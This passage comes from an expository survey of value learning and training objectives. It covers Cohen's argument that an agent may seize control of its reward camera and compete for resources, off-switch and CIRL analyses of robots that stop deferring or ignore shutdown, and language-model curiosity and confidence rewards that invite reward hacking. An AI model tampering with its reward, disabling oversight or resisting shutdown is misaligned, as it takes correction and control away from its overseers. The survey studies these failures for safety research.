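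*MONA* (2025) also has the agent look only one step ahead, but a human judges the long-term value of each action. The paper proves that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner does. The MONA agent still has an incentive to control its immediate approval, so it can still gain by fooling the overseer within a single step.

### When the agent can change what people want

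Direct learning protects people's values by treating them as a fact that the agent can't alter. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, who rates further exposure at 100. If the system scores each step by what Bob wants at the time, three steps of exposure come to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Converting him therefore scores best over any period longer than two steps.

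Scoring everything by Bob's initial wishes avoids this if he starts out as a sceptic. If he starts out as a believer, the system will show him conspiracy theories forever, even if he would otherwise have come to doubt them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that some encourage influence people wouldn't want, while the others are so cautious that in many settings the best action is to do nothing.

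*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting a system's influence on a person's preferences. It compares how those preferences would develop under the system with how they would develop under a baseline policy, and it caps both the total difference and the change in any one step. For a tutoring system, the baseline might be a human tutor. The designer has to choose the baseline and the caps. Because the caps limit the size of a change regardless of how the system caused it, changing a student's mind with a proof could count as much toward the caps as changing it with flattery.

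## What evidence about values leaves undecided

Even if a designer stops the agent from faking its rewards, picking convenient teachers or changing what people want, the agent may still learn the wrong values, because evidence it hasn't manipulated can fit several accounts of what is valuable.

### Two readings of reward

*Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent can't tell from ordinary experience what its reward measures. Its example is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, showing how good the world is compared with how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The box is never wrong, so any problem that arises can't come from a badly chosen score.

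The agent has to work out whether its reward is the number on the box (the *distal* reading) or the number the camera records (the *proximal* reading). As with the delusional function, evidence from an accurate signal can't distinguish between the two, so an agent that starts out four times as confident in the distal reading will still be exactly four times as confident in it after a million rewards.

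An experiment could distinguish the readings. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent holds a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The agent receives a reward of 1, which refutes the distal reading. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains that the agent's best plan is then to control what the camera sees and keep anyone from interfering. More energy and better defences would always make its control of the camera slightly more secure, so it would compete with people for resources.

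Whether the experiment is worth running depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose it gives the proximal reading a probability of 20%, its work keeps the number on the box at 0.6, and that number would drop to 0 during the one-step test. If the proximal reading is right, the agent gains 0.4 in that step and in every later one. If it is wrong, the agent loses 0.6 once. Over 1,000 steps, the test has an expected value of 0.2 · 0.4 · 1,000 − 0.8 · 0.6, or about 79.5. Over five steps, the expected value is −0.08, so an agent that looks only that far ahead would leave the camera alone.

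The full argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen defends in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He also accepts that some designs could violate them.

| Assumption about an advanced agent | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person | A trained network that never considers reward |
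| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | A quantilizer, or an agent that assumes the worst about unfamiliar plans |
| It has no large initial bias against the proximal reading | A program that has only ever played chess |
| It can test the two readings cheaply | A short-sighted agent, or one that no longer receives rewards |
| With enough possible actions, it can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out, including seizing control of its reward | BoMAI, sealed in a room with its operator |
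| It beats less capable opponents whenever winning is possible | An agent no more capable than the people opposing it |

The third assumption depends on what else the agent has to model. For a chess program, "reward comes from winning" is a much shorter hypothesis than one that describes the Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records wins. If the longer hypothesis needs 100 extra bits, it starts with 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the shorter one, and no experiment to test it would be worthwhile. An agent that works in the physical world already has to model cameras and computers, so the hypothesis that reward comes from the recorded signal might need only a few extra bits.

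A designer could hold up misleading sheets of paper during training and press a button to tell the agent those rewards don't count. Cohen replied to Hear This Idea that the training would still fit a slightly longer proximal reading, in which reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Many such exceptions might make the proximal reading too complicated for the agent to give it much weight, and he would like researchers to find out whether that could work.

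The first assumption is the most disputed. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that agents trained by reinforcement learning generally do not try to maximize reward. A 2023 note limits the argument to methods that learn a policy directly. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, the agent has to use the first few attempts to work out what counts as success, and then pursue it.

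This answer shows that such an agent must treat some observation as evidence about its goal, but not that the observation will be the reward. For instance, the agent might care only about the score on the screen, though Cohen points out that it would then have a reason to interfere with what it sees there. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds goals that fit the same training, such as wanting high reinforcement for each individual action, or wanting to be deployed whatever the reward. So the two readings are probably not the only ones. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the opposing view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and calls for proofs or experiments showing which ones.

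Another objection is that evolution selected people for their number of descendants, yet few people try to maximize that number. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and selects only among lives people have actually lived. It has not had time to adapt anyone to sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world could test policies in imagined situations before they arise.

Learning from people instead of rewards doesn't remove the ambiguity. If an assistant learns its goal from the choices someone types, the goal could be whatever the person is trying to achieve or whatever the arriving keystrokes indicate. Cohen makes a similar point about a person who judges possible histories of the agent's actions and observations. In one such history, the agent might secretly launch other agents that keep its observations looking normal. The person can't be expected to notice, so they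 would give that history the same label as a good one.

Cohen sees promise in agents that stop receiving rewards and know it. Such an agent can't test the two readings, so it maximizes their weighted average. With weights of 80% and 20%, improving the world alone is worth at most 0.8 per step and holding up the paper alone at most 0.2, but doing both could be worth nearly 1. The agent would therefore try to make the world very good and also use vast resources to protect a sheet of paper. Everitt's counterfactual learner should behave similarly if its default policy never tampers with the reward, since that policy would never produce the evidence needed to tell the readings apart. But these agents lose much of their ability to refine their understanding of the goal.

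### Values or mistakes

Learning from people has a further difficulty, which remains even if the agent knows exactly what someone would do in every situation. What people do depends both on what they value and on how well they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent a person by a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns the reward function into behaviour, π:

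p(R) = π

The agent can observe only the human's policy, π. Every reward function R is compatible with π, because there is always a planner (a map from reward functions to policies) that ignores R and produces π anyway.

Suppose Anna takes fruit in the canteen when she has time to think and cake when she is in a hurry. At least four accounts predict this perfectly, but they disagree about what an assistant should hand her when she is in a hurry:

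| What Anna values | How she chooses | What to hand her |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit 1, cake 0 | Best option with time, worst in a hurry | Fruit |
| Fruit −1, cake 0 | Worst option with time, best in a hurry | Cake |
| 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Always the best option | Cake |
| Nothing | Fruit with time, cake in a hurry, whatever her values | Either |

The first two accounts are the most worrying pair. The second reverses both Anna's values and her planner, and the reversals cancel out, so both accounts predict the same behaviour. Asking her wouldn't help by itself. If she says she prefers fruit, that is more behaviour, which the second account can explain as another mistake.

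Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simpler account doesn't work here, although scientists often choose this way between theories that fit the data equally well, and AIXI's starting weights also favor simplicity. Any account that predicts π must contain enough information to compute π. The last two accounts in the table contain little else, so they are close to the shortest possible. The second account is about as long as the first, since reversing two signs takes only a few bits. A difference of three bits would make the shorter account eight times as probable as the other, and nothing Anna did would change that ratio.

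Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true account of a person is probably much longer than the third and fourth kinds, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail. For example, an irrelevant number can affect how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their results about simplicity require a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true account is one character long.

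A wrong choice could lead to a very large loss. If every reward function remains possible, then for any policy the agent follows, there is at least one reward function under which it loses half as much as the worst possible policy could.

The usual solution is to assume that people are *noisily rational*, choosing each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. This rules out the reversed account, but it can lead an assistant to mistake consistent errors for preferences. Suppose Anna chooses cake over fruit on four days out of five because she is in a hurry on those days. An assistant that ignores the hurry concludes that cake is worth ln 4, or about 1.4, more to her than fruit. More days of the same behaviour would make it more confident in that conclusion.

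People constantly judge each other's motives and mistakes, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would solve the problem. One might be that people usually mean what they say when they are calm and have nothing to gain by lying. This assumption would favour fruit, but only because the designer had decided to treat Anna's calm statements as reliable.

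De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is more hopeful about a related problem, that people care about far more than their actions can show. The paper argues that human values have a structure that would help an AI predict a person's other values from a limited sample. This could make learning much more efficient, but Armstrong and Mindermann's agent already has a complete record of behaviour. The structure would help that agent only if it ruled out the reversed and trivial accounts, in which case it would itself be a normative assumption.

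### New situations and new concepts

A designer can label outcomes as good or bad instead of inferring values from behaviour. Soares's 2015 report *The Value Learning Problem* discusses this approach and the *unforeseen inductions* it can lead to, in which the agent generalizes from its examples in a way nobody intended.

Suppose the museum labels recordings of 1,000 nights as good or bad. On every good night the door is locked and the guard's lamp is lit, and on every bad night neither is true. "The door is locked" and "the lamp is lit" both fit all 1,000 labels. If ten features are all present on every good night and all absent on every bad one, then 1,023 rules of the form "all of these features must be present" fit the labels, one for each non-empty selection of the ten. The robot can satisfy some of these rules by switching on a lamp.

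More recordings of the same kind would not help. The robot could instead look for situations in which its remaining rules give different answers and ask the staff about those, which would quickly show whether the door or the lamp matters. But a capable agent may create situations unlike any in the recordings, and the staff may not understand them well enough to label them correctly.

The terms an agent uses to describe the world can change too. *Ontology identification* describes the problem of giving an agent a goal when its representation of the world is likely to change in ways its developers did not foresee. (An *ontology* is the set of things that a model treats as existing.) The tutorial uses the example of a program with unlimited computing power that is supposed to make as much diamond as possible. The example leaves out the difficulty of deciding what people value, since diamond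 is much simpler to specify than a good life.

The designer might define diamond as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. That works while the agent's model contains atoms, but the agent may later find a better theory. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems* (2011) points out that a quantum model may contain no reference to atoms. The utility function then has nothing to count. If it returns 0 for every state of the new model, the agent becomes indifferent between all outcomes. If it counts whatever in the new model most resembles an atom, what the agent pursues depends on how it measures resemblance.

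Being uncertain about values doesn't solve this. A value learner might have a million candidate utility functions, but if all of them refer to atoms, none will work in a new model that has no atoms. The agent can use the weights on the candidates to judge which one best fits the evidence, but not to translate any of them into the new model.

AIXI avoids the problem because its utility comes from its observations, which stay the same whatever theory it uses to explain them. A knowledge-seeker also avoids it, because information gain depends only on the agent's weights. But neither objective refers to diamonds or people. *Ontological Crises* finds AIXI's solution unsatisfactory because designers care about what an agent does to its environment.

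In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong treats both kinds of change as versions of one problem, how to extend a concept beyond the cases it was learned from. These range from a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to a change in an agent's whole picture of the world that leaves it unclear what the old concept should now mean. He considers this problem central to AI alignment.

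### When a value learner stops deferring

One might hope to tolerate all these errors by keeping the agent uncertain, so that it lets people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) explains why uncertainty could have this effect. A robot is considering an action whose utility to a person is U, which the person knows and the robot doesn't. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or defer to the person, who will either allow the action or switch the robot off. If the person always makes the right decision, the options are worth

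acting: average of U

switching off: 0

deferring: average of max(U, 0)

Deferring is never worse than the alternatives. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting is worth 2, and deferring is worth 6 because the person will prevent the bad outcome. The difference, 4, is the value of what the robot expects to learn from the person's decision. If the robot thinks there is a 99% chance that the action is worth 10, that value falls to 0.1, and at 100% it is zero.

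People also make mistakes. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, and the robot thinks the action is good with probability q. Deferring then beats acting only if

1 − q > e

so the robot defers only while it thinks it is more likely than the person to be wrong. If the person errs 5% of the time, a robot that is 99% sure gets 9.8 by acting and only 9.4 by deferring. It has a reason to disable the off switch.

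*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when people are not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a value learner obeys shutdown requests under conditions including that it knows everything the person has observed and that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

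A robot with accurate beliefs stops deferring only when deferring would do more harm than good on average, but a robot with a bad prior can become just as confident. Suppose the museum robot has two candidate functions, one that favours keeping the door locked at all times and one that favours opening it to the public at night. They start with equal weights, and each staff action is twice as likely under the first. After five observations, the first has a probability of 32/33, or 97%, and the robot stops deferring to people who err 5% of the time. Neither function accounts for fire, so if a fire breaks out and the staff try to stop the robot from keeping the door locked, it will probably treat this as one of their mistakes.

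Carey (2017) builds a series of games around this problem in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and a machine both pursue the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The person's reward depends on a number, θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50, and a safe alternative is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that causes the machine to value the first action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

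The faulty machine always takes the first action, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. Even if it correctly infers from the person's orders that θ is 1, it only rates the action higher. The machine is faulty and θ is 1 in 5% of cases, and each results in a loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person expects to lose overall whatever orders they give.

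Adding a shutdown action doesn't help, because the faulty machine values shutting down at 0 and carrying on at 2 or 54. Earlier theorems about deference don't apply, since they require the machine to have correct beliefs about θ and to know how θ determines the reward. The games show that uncertainty about θ doesn't protect against an error in something the machine takes for granted. Carey chose the numbers to make the failure costly, so the games don't show how common such errors would be.

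A check on the machine's predictions can miss the error too. One proposal has the machine follow orders at first, then defer forever if its model predicted those orders badly. Carey imagines a machine that can't tell a good action from a bad one, and performs the bad one whenever it tries to do either. It sees the person choose "the action" every time, concludes that its model is perfect, and keeps performing the bad action indefinitely. If the good action is to shut down, the machine will ignore every later request to do so.

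In Carey's game, hard-coding the machine to obey shutdown orders works better. The person can ask for the safe action and then shut down any machine that does something else, which earns 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty machine can reach its goal by a route where nobody can shut it down, it will take that route, because people occasionally give the wrong order. A simple version of Armstrong's scheme compensates the machine for shutting down. The machine then takes the detour if doing so leaves it even slightly better off, and accepts the off switch if the detour leaves it slightly worse off.

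Carey therefore wants a small, separately verified module that can override the rest of the machine. The machine should have no incentive to remove this module and a slight incentive to keep it. These properties should hold even if the prior or the reward function is badly wrong. Carey thinks such a system could probably be described within CIRL, but gives no design for one.

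## Curiosity rewards in the training of language models

Engineers seldom build an agent whose only goal is knowledge. More often they keep a reward for the task and add a second number, called a curiosity bonus, that pays the agent for meeting something new:

total reward = task reward + β · curiosity bonus

The constant β sets the weight of the curiosity bonus. Suppose a maze gives a reward of 1 at the exit and nothing anywhere else. An agent that moves at random may never reach the exit, and then it has no reward to learn from. A bonus for entering unfamiliar rooms gives it something to learn from on the way.

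A program computes the bonus and delivers it like any other reward, so these agents are not strictly knowledge-seekers. But the formula for the bonus often matches the utility function of one of the ideal agents. When it does, the ideal agent's failures suggest what training might produce.

### Turning curiosity into a number

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed two curiosity bonuses in 1991, which Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, set side by side. In both, the agent trains a network, called a world model, to predict its next observation. The error, e, is the distance between the prediction and what the agent then observes:

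prediction error: bonus = e before training on the observation

learning progress: bonus = e before training − e after training

Suppose the world model's error is 5 when the agent enters a new corridor, and one training step cuts it to 3. An agent rewarded for prediction error receives 5, while an agent rewarded for learning progress receives 2, the reduction in error. In front of a screen of random dots, the error stays at about 5 after the training step, so the prediction-error reward is still about 5 and the learning-progress reward is about 0.

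A simpler bonus shrinks with the number of visits to a place. For example, it can be 1/√n on the nth visit, so the bonus for the hundredth visit is a tenth of the bonus for the first. Counting works badly for an agent whose observations are camera images, because almost every image is new.

Information gain, the KL agent's utility, is harder to compute because the agent needs a probability for every possible setting of its world model. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) notes that even approximate versions take a lot of computation and are hard to scale to complex images. One substitute is to train several world models and reward the agent where their predictions disagree. Models that have all seen plenty of random dots will predict the same average picture, so the agent eventually stops getting a reward for watching the screen.

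### The noisy television

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. Their bonus was the surprisal of the next observation:

bonus = −log p(next observation | current observation, action)

This is the Shannon agent's utility for a single step, with a trained network in place of the mixture. The agents never received the game's score as a reward, yet they outscored random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the network encoded the images. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers tend to lay out games so that exploring earns points. The agents also learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict; an ideal knowledge-seeker protects itself for much the same reason.

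Burda and colleagues did not see agents drawn to noise in these games, so they built a test for it. Their agent started in a maze of nine rooms, as far as possible from a goal with a reward of 1. Agents trained only on that reward never found the goal, while agents with an added curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the television to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, though with enough training some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

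*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) described an agent that watches leaves move in the breeze forever because it can't predict every pixel. The paper's remedy was to predict only features of the scene that the agent can affect or that affect the agent. This removes the reward for watching leaves, but not for watching a television that the agent can switch with a remote control.

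Later that year, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reported the problem in an ordinary game, Montezuma's Revenge. The version used sometimes repeats the player's last action at random to stop agents from memorizing a winning sequence, so an agent near a doorway couldn't predict whether its next step would take it through. The agent with a prediction-error bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms. It averaged 400 points, while an agent with no bonus averaged 2,497.

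Their own method, *random network distillation* (RND), averaged 8,152. It gives the agent a different prediction problem, in which a network with random, fixed parameters turns each observation into a list of numbers and a second network learns to reproduce that list. The first network always produces the same list for the same observation, so a large error usually means that the agent has seen few similar observations.

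Once RND agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often kept interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues called this "dancing with skulls" and suggest that such situations stay novel because they are hard to reach and survive. In their set-up, the curiosity bonus also kept accumulating after a "game over", so dying reduced an agent's curiosity reward only because the agent had to spend time getting back to where it was.

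### Subtracting the noise

Later methods try to pay only for the part of the error that learning can remove. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, train the world model to predict how far off it will be because of chance, and they subtract that estimate from the squared error. Bhaskara and Wang use a separate network to estimate the error that will remain once the world model has finished training:

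bonus = e now − estimate of the final e

The KL agent's expected information gain has the same shape, since it too leaves out the uncertainty that learning can't remove.

Bhaskara and Wang compared bonuses on a 30×30 grid. Each square in one half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white dots. Each square in the other half shows a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps they measured the world model's error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs:

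| Bonus | Final error on learnable squares |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND, applied to the dots | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Learning progress over one step | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| RND, applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus true noise | 1.74 |

A model with no information about the dots would predict grey for each one and have an error of √(200 · 0.25), or about 7.07. So the agent with the prediction-error bonus learned essentially nothing about the half it could have learned. RND did almost as badly when it received the dots, because every random pattern is a new observation even though the prediction problem is deterministic. Learning progress should ignore noise in theory, but it did worse than random moves because a single observation gives a very rough estimate of it. However,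 random moves are a strong baseline on an open grid, and this small world contains exactly the difficulty that the winning bonus was designed for.

Hou and colleagues tested a smoother estimate of learning progress in a task where an agent drives a car in a valley. In one version, an extra action froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. Adding this action cut the share of situations their agent visited from 76.5% to 67.0%. The share fell from 91.2% to 61.0% for an agent rewarded for disagreement among several models, and from 90.9% to 12.8% for one with a prediction-error bonus. Without the noise, however, four of the six rival methods explored more than theirs.

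They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that their bonus is at least a constant times the information gain, and that it is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. The lower bound doesn't show that a larger bonus means a larger gain, although they call the bonus a monotone indicator of information gain.

### Paying a language model for unusual text

Reinforcement learning tends to make a language model's outputs more alike. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model, which is a network trained on human judgements, scores the outputs, and the language model often settles on a narrow style that scores well. When the reward comes from a program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem, the model may settle too early on one way of solving it. Curiosity bonuses are meant to slow this loss of variety.

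Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use prediction error. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each token, a small network predicts how the language model's internal representation of the text will change, and

bonus = ½ · distance between the predicted and actual representation

The bonus is zero whenever the model has chosen its most probable token, so only about 20% of tokens can earn it.

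Writing differs from watching television because the small network faces no randomness. The new text is the old text plus the chosen token, and the network is told which token that is. Any lasting error must come from the network's own limits, which can also trap an agent, as Burda and colleagues point out in their study of 54 environments. But the language model chooses its tokens at random, and the bonus rewards only the less likely ones. In that respect, the model resembles an agent that seeks randomness and can produce it by changing the television channel with a remote control.

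On a summarization task with a 2-billion-parameter model, the bonus raised the share of distinct word sequences, a measure of variety, from 0.21 to 0.28, and the average score from the reward model from 0.90 to 0.95. When Sun and colleagues let every token earn a bonus, variety hardly changed but the score dropped to 0.88. This is a mild form of the failure one would expect from an entropy-seeker, which gains surprise but produces worse text. The raw bonus was much larger than the reward, so they gave it a small weight, and the experiment doesn't show what a large weight would have done.

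Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried counting. They sorted answers to mathematics problems into cells according to their overall content, planning to reward answers in rarely visited cells, but most answers landed in the same few cells. They then turned to the model's own probabilities. For an answer of T tokens,

B = −(1/T) · Σ log π(token | question and earlier tokens)

where π is the probability that the model gave to the token it chose. This is the Shannon utility again, averaged over tokens, except that the model is now surprised by its own words. On average, B equals the model's uncertainty about its next token, so the model could maximize it by writing gibberish. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, picking every token at random would score about 11.9 per token, far more than any readable text.

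Dai and colleagues warn about exactly this, and limit the bonus in two ways:

reward = r + ω · min( |r|/κ, α · B )

Here r is the reward for correctness, κ caps the bonus, α scales it, and ω is a weight that shrinks during training. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, κ is 2 and ω starts at 1. Right answers then earn between 1 and 1.5, and wrong ones between −1 and −0.5, so a wrong answer always earns less than a right one, however strange it is.

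They trained a model with 4 billion parameters. Its average accuracy on problems from two years of AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from about 21% to about 23.5%, which is less than one extra problem in a 30-problem set. On the 2024 problems, the chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts rose more, from 41.9% to 48.5%.

When the researchers held ω constant, the gain disappeared. Average accuracy over four sets of problems was 48.2%, the same as with no bonus, compared with 50.6% when they kept the bonus high at first and then removed it abruptly. The model's uncertainty about its next token kept fluctuating. So a permanent reward for surprise did interfere with the task, even when capped, though the model's output didn't become gibberish.

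The cap also protects less than it seems to, because the training method rescales rewards. It compares several answers to the same question, subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward and dividing by the spread. If every answer is wrong, the rewards differ only in their bonuses. Two wrong answers with rewards of −0.9 and −0.7 become −1 and 1, just as a wrong and a right answer would. By these formulas, training on a question that the model never gets right can push it towards stranger wrong answers at full strength, however small ω is, until the bonus disappears. Dai and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it may partly explain why removing the bonus worked better than fading it out.

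Their other bonus is closer to the KL agent. During training, some methods use a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward an answer will get. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several outputs, each trained on a different random part of the data, and rewarded the model where the outputs disagreed. Randomness alone can't keep this bonus high, because outputs trained on enough similar answers will all predict the same average. As expected, disagreement fell steadily during training and was lower on the training problems than on unfamiliar ones. Average accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.6% with 16 outputs but hardly changed with two.

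### Paying a search agent for information

A language model that searches the web may run several searches before it answers. If it gets a reward only at the end, training can't easily tell which searches helped. *A²TGPO* (2026) describes a remedy that Guoqing Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025 as Information Gain-based Policy Optimization, or IGPO. After every turn except the last, the reward is

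gain = P(correct answer after the turn) − P(correct answer before it)

where P is the probability that the model itself gives to the correct answer, which the trainer knows. The last turn earns the ordinary reward for the final answer.

Suppose the model initially gives the correct answer a probability of 0.10. One search raises this to 0.15 and the next to 0.70, so the searches earn rewards of 0.05 and 0.55. A page of random characters would earn about nothing, which avoids the noisy television problem. The model also can't increase its total reward by forgetting and relearning. If a misleading page lowers the probability from 0.70 to 0.40, the reward for that turn is -0.30, and returning to 0.70 only cancels the loss. Before any rescaling, the rewards always add up to the final probability minus the initial one.

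Guessing yields no reward on average. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.4, and writing a guess into its search query makes it certain of that guess. If Paris is right, the reward is 0.6 when the model guesses Paris and −0.4 when it guesses something else. If it guesses each answer with the probability it assigns to that answer, the average reward is 0.4 · 0.6 − 0.6 · 0.4 = 0. Training would still reinforce the lucky guesses, so the model could memorize answers to the training questions instead of learning to search. An ordinary reward for correct answers has the same weakness.

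IGPO's reward resembles the KL agent's utility but is much narrower. The KL agent gets utility from anything that reduces its uncertainty, whereas IGPO rewards only progress towards one answer that somebody already knows. This reintroduces Orseau's "teacher" and restores most of the control that people lack over a pure knowledge-seeker. A search agent trained this way gets no reward for learning how to disable its monitor unless that helps it find the answer.

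The more likely failure is that the model becomes gullible. The reward measures how far a page moves the model towards the right answer, and a forum post that simply states the answer may move it as far as a careful source does. This does no harm during training, because pages that mislead the model reduce its reward. But the model may learn to trust confident pages in general, and later face questions on which such pages are wrong. The reward formula allows this failure, but no experiment has shown it here.

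Researchers have since used the same measure in other ways. *CIGPO* (2026) applies it to agents that choose which block of evidence to read next. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses information gain to choose which partly finished searches to continue. The program picks each search with a probability proportional to exp(γ · value), where the value measures how informative the search has been. With γ = 5, if one search has a value of 0.4 and another 0.1, the program picks the first about 82% of the time. *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026) uses information gain in distillation, where a model learns from a teacher model. Using the measure to choose examples may weaken the incentive to inflate it, but the chosen examples still affect what the model learns.

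### Paying a model for being sure

Checking answers requires someone to know them. To avoid this, a developer could reward a model for its own confidence, which is the perplexity bonus from *CDE* with its sign reversed:

confidence = (1/T) · Σ log π(token | question and earlier tokens)

The highest possible value is 0, which the model gets when it gives every token it writes a probability of 1. Alternatively, the developer could sample many answers to the same question and reward each for the share of the others that match it. On average this comes to

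agreement = Σ P(answer)²

which is the Square agent's expected utility with its sign reversed. Both rewards turn an entropy-seeker into something like Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker. Here the thing to be predicted is the model's own answer, so the model already has a delusion box. It can always make itself easier to predict.

Such a reward can raise accuracy at first. Suppose a model answers 70 questions correctly 60% of the time, and another 30 correctly 40% of the time, giving the same wrong answer otherwise. It gets 54 right on average. If training makes it always give its most frequent answer, it will get 70 right, although it has learned no new mathematics. Its agreement is now 1, the maximum, on every question. But a model that answers "1" to every question also has an agreement of 1, so both get the same reward. If the first model's answers to hard questions remain scattered,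 further training could push it towards the second.

Confidence is also a poor guide to correctness in some trained models. Dai and colleagues found that, early in training without a bonus, the model was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The gap shrank as training went on and then vanished, which they call "calibration collapse". Rewarding confidence at that point would have reinforced errors as much as correct answers. Their perplexity bonus preserved the gap because it penalizes errors more when the model is confident in them.

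The predicted failure has already appeared with a related signal, when models in the earlier experiment inflated the grades they gave their own answers. A small weight on such grades offers little protection, because they may be the whole reward. Developers use them when they have no correct answers to check against.

### What small weights and short episodes hold back

Novelty bonuses have done limited damage to language models largely because another part of the reward constrains the text. In *CDE*, that part is a program that checks the answer. Where no such program exists, curiosity may help a model find text that fools the reward model, much as exploration helps a reward maximizer find the delusion box. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025), which rewards answers for differing from one another, lists as an open problem how to encourage exploration without checkable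 answers while limiting reward hacking.

Sun and colleagues work in that setting and mainly measure quality with the same reward model they train against, so a model that had learned to exploit it would appear to have improved. They also had GPT-4 grade the models' answers to a separate set of questions. All four models scored higher with the curiosity bonus than without it. The 2-billion-parameter model, for example, scored 5.68 out of 10 instead of 5.35. This is some evidence against serious exploitation of the reward model at the bonus weight they used.

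When episodes are short, training has little chance to reinforce a plan to gain power for the sake of future knowledge, even if the model could carry one out. The ideal knowledge-seeker disables its off switch or takes a city's electricity because it expects to learn more later. A model that earns its bonus on a single summary gains nothing from what happens after the summary ends. A search agent has a few more turns, but its rewards also stop when it answers.

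Some researchers want to remove this limit. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, proposes agents that live continuously in the physical world with learning progress as their core objective. The objective subtracts penalties for observation, energy, computation and memory. Csaky expects such an agent to seek better sensors, more ways to act and more computing power whenever the faster learning would outweigh these penalties. The objective has no term for harm to others, so if the agent used a city's electricity, it would count only the penalty for its own energy use and not any harm to residents.

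Current networks may not be able to sustain curiosity-driven behaviour indefinitely. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) introduces an objective that rewards an agent for increasingly complex behaviour that it can still learn to predict. An agent can satisfy this objective by continually changing its own behaviour, which gives it an endless supply of learnable surprises, much like running new calculations in a delusion box. In the paper's experiments, standard nonlinear deep networks struggled to sustain this.

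## Learned reward models in the training of language models

No program can check whether a summary is fair or a piece of advice is sensible, so developers train a reward model on human judgements. A reward model is closer than any other widely used objective to a utility function learned from evidence about what people want.

### From comparisons to a score

In the usual method, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score, r(x, y). The *Bradley–Terry model* turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

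P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

loss = −log P(the choice the person made)

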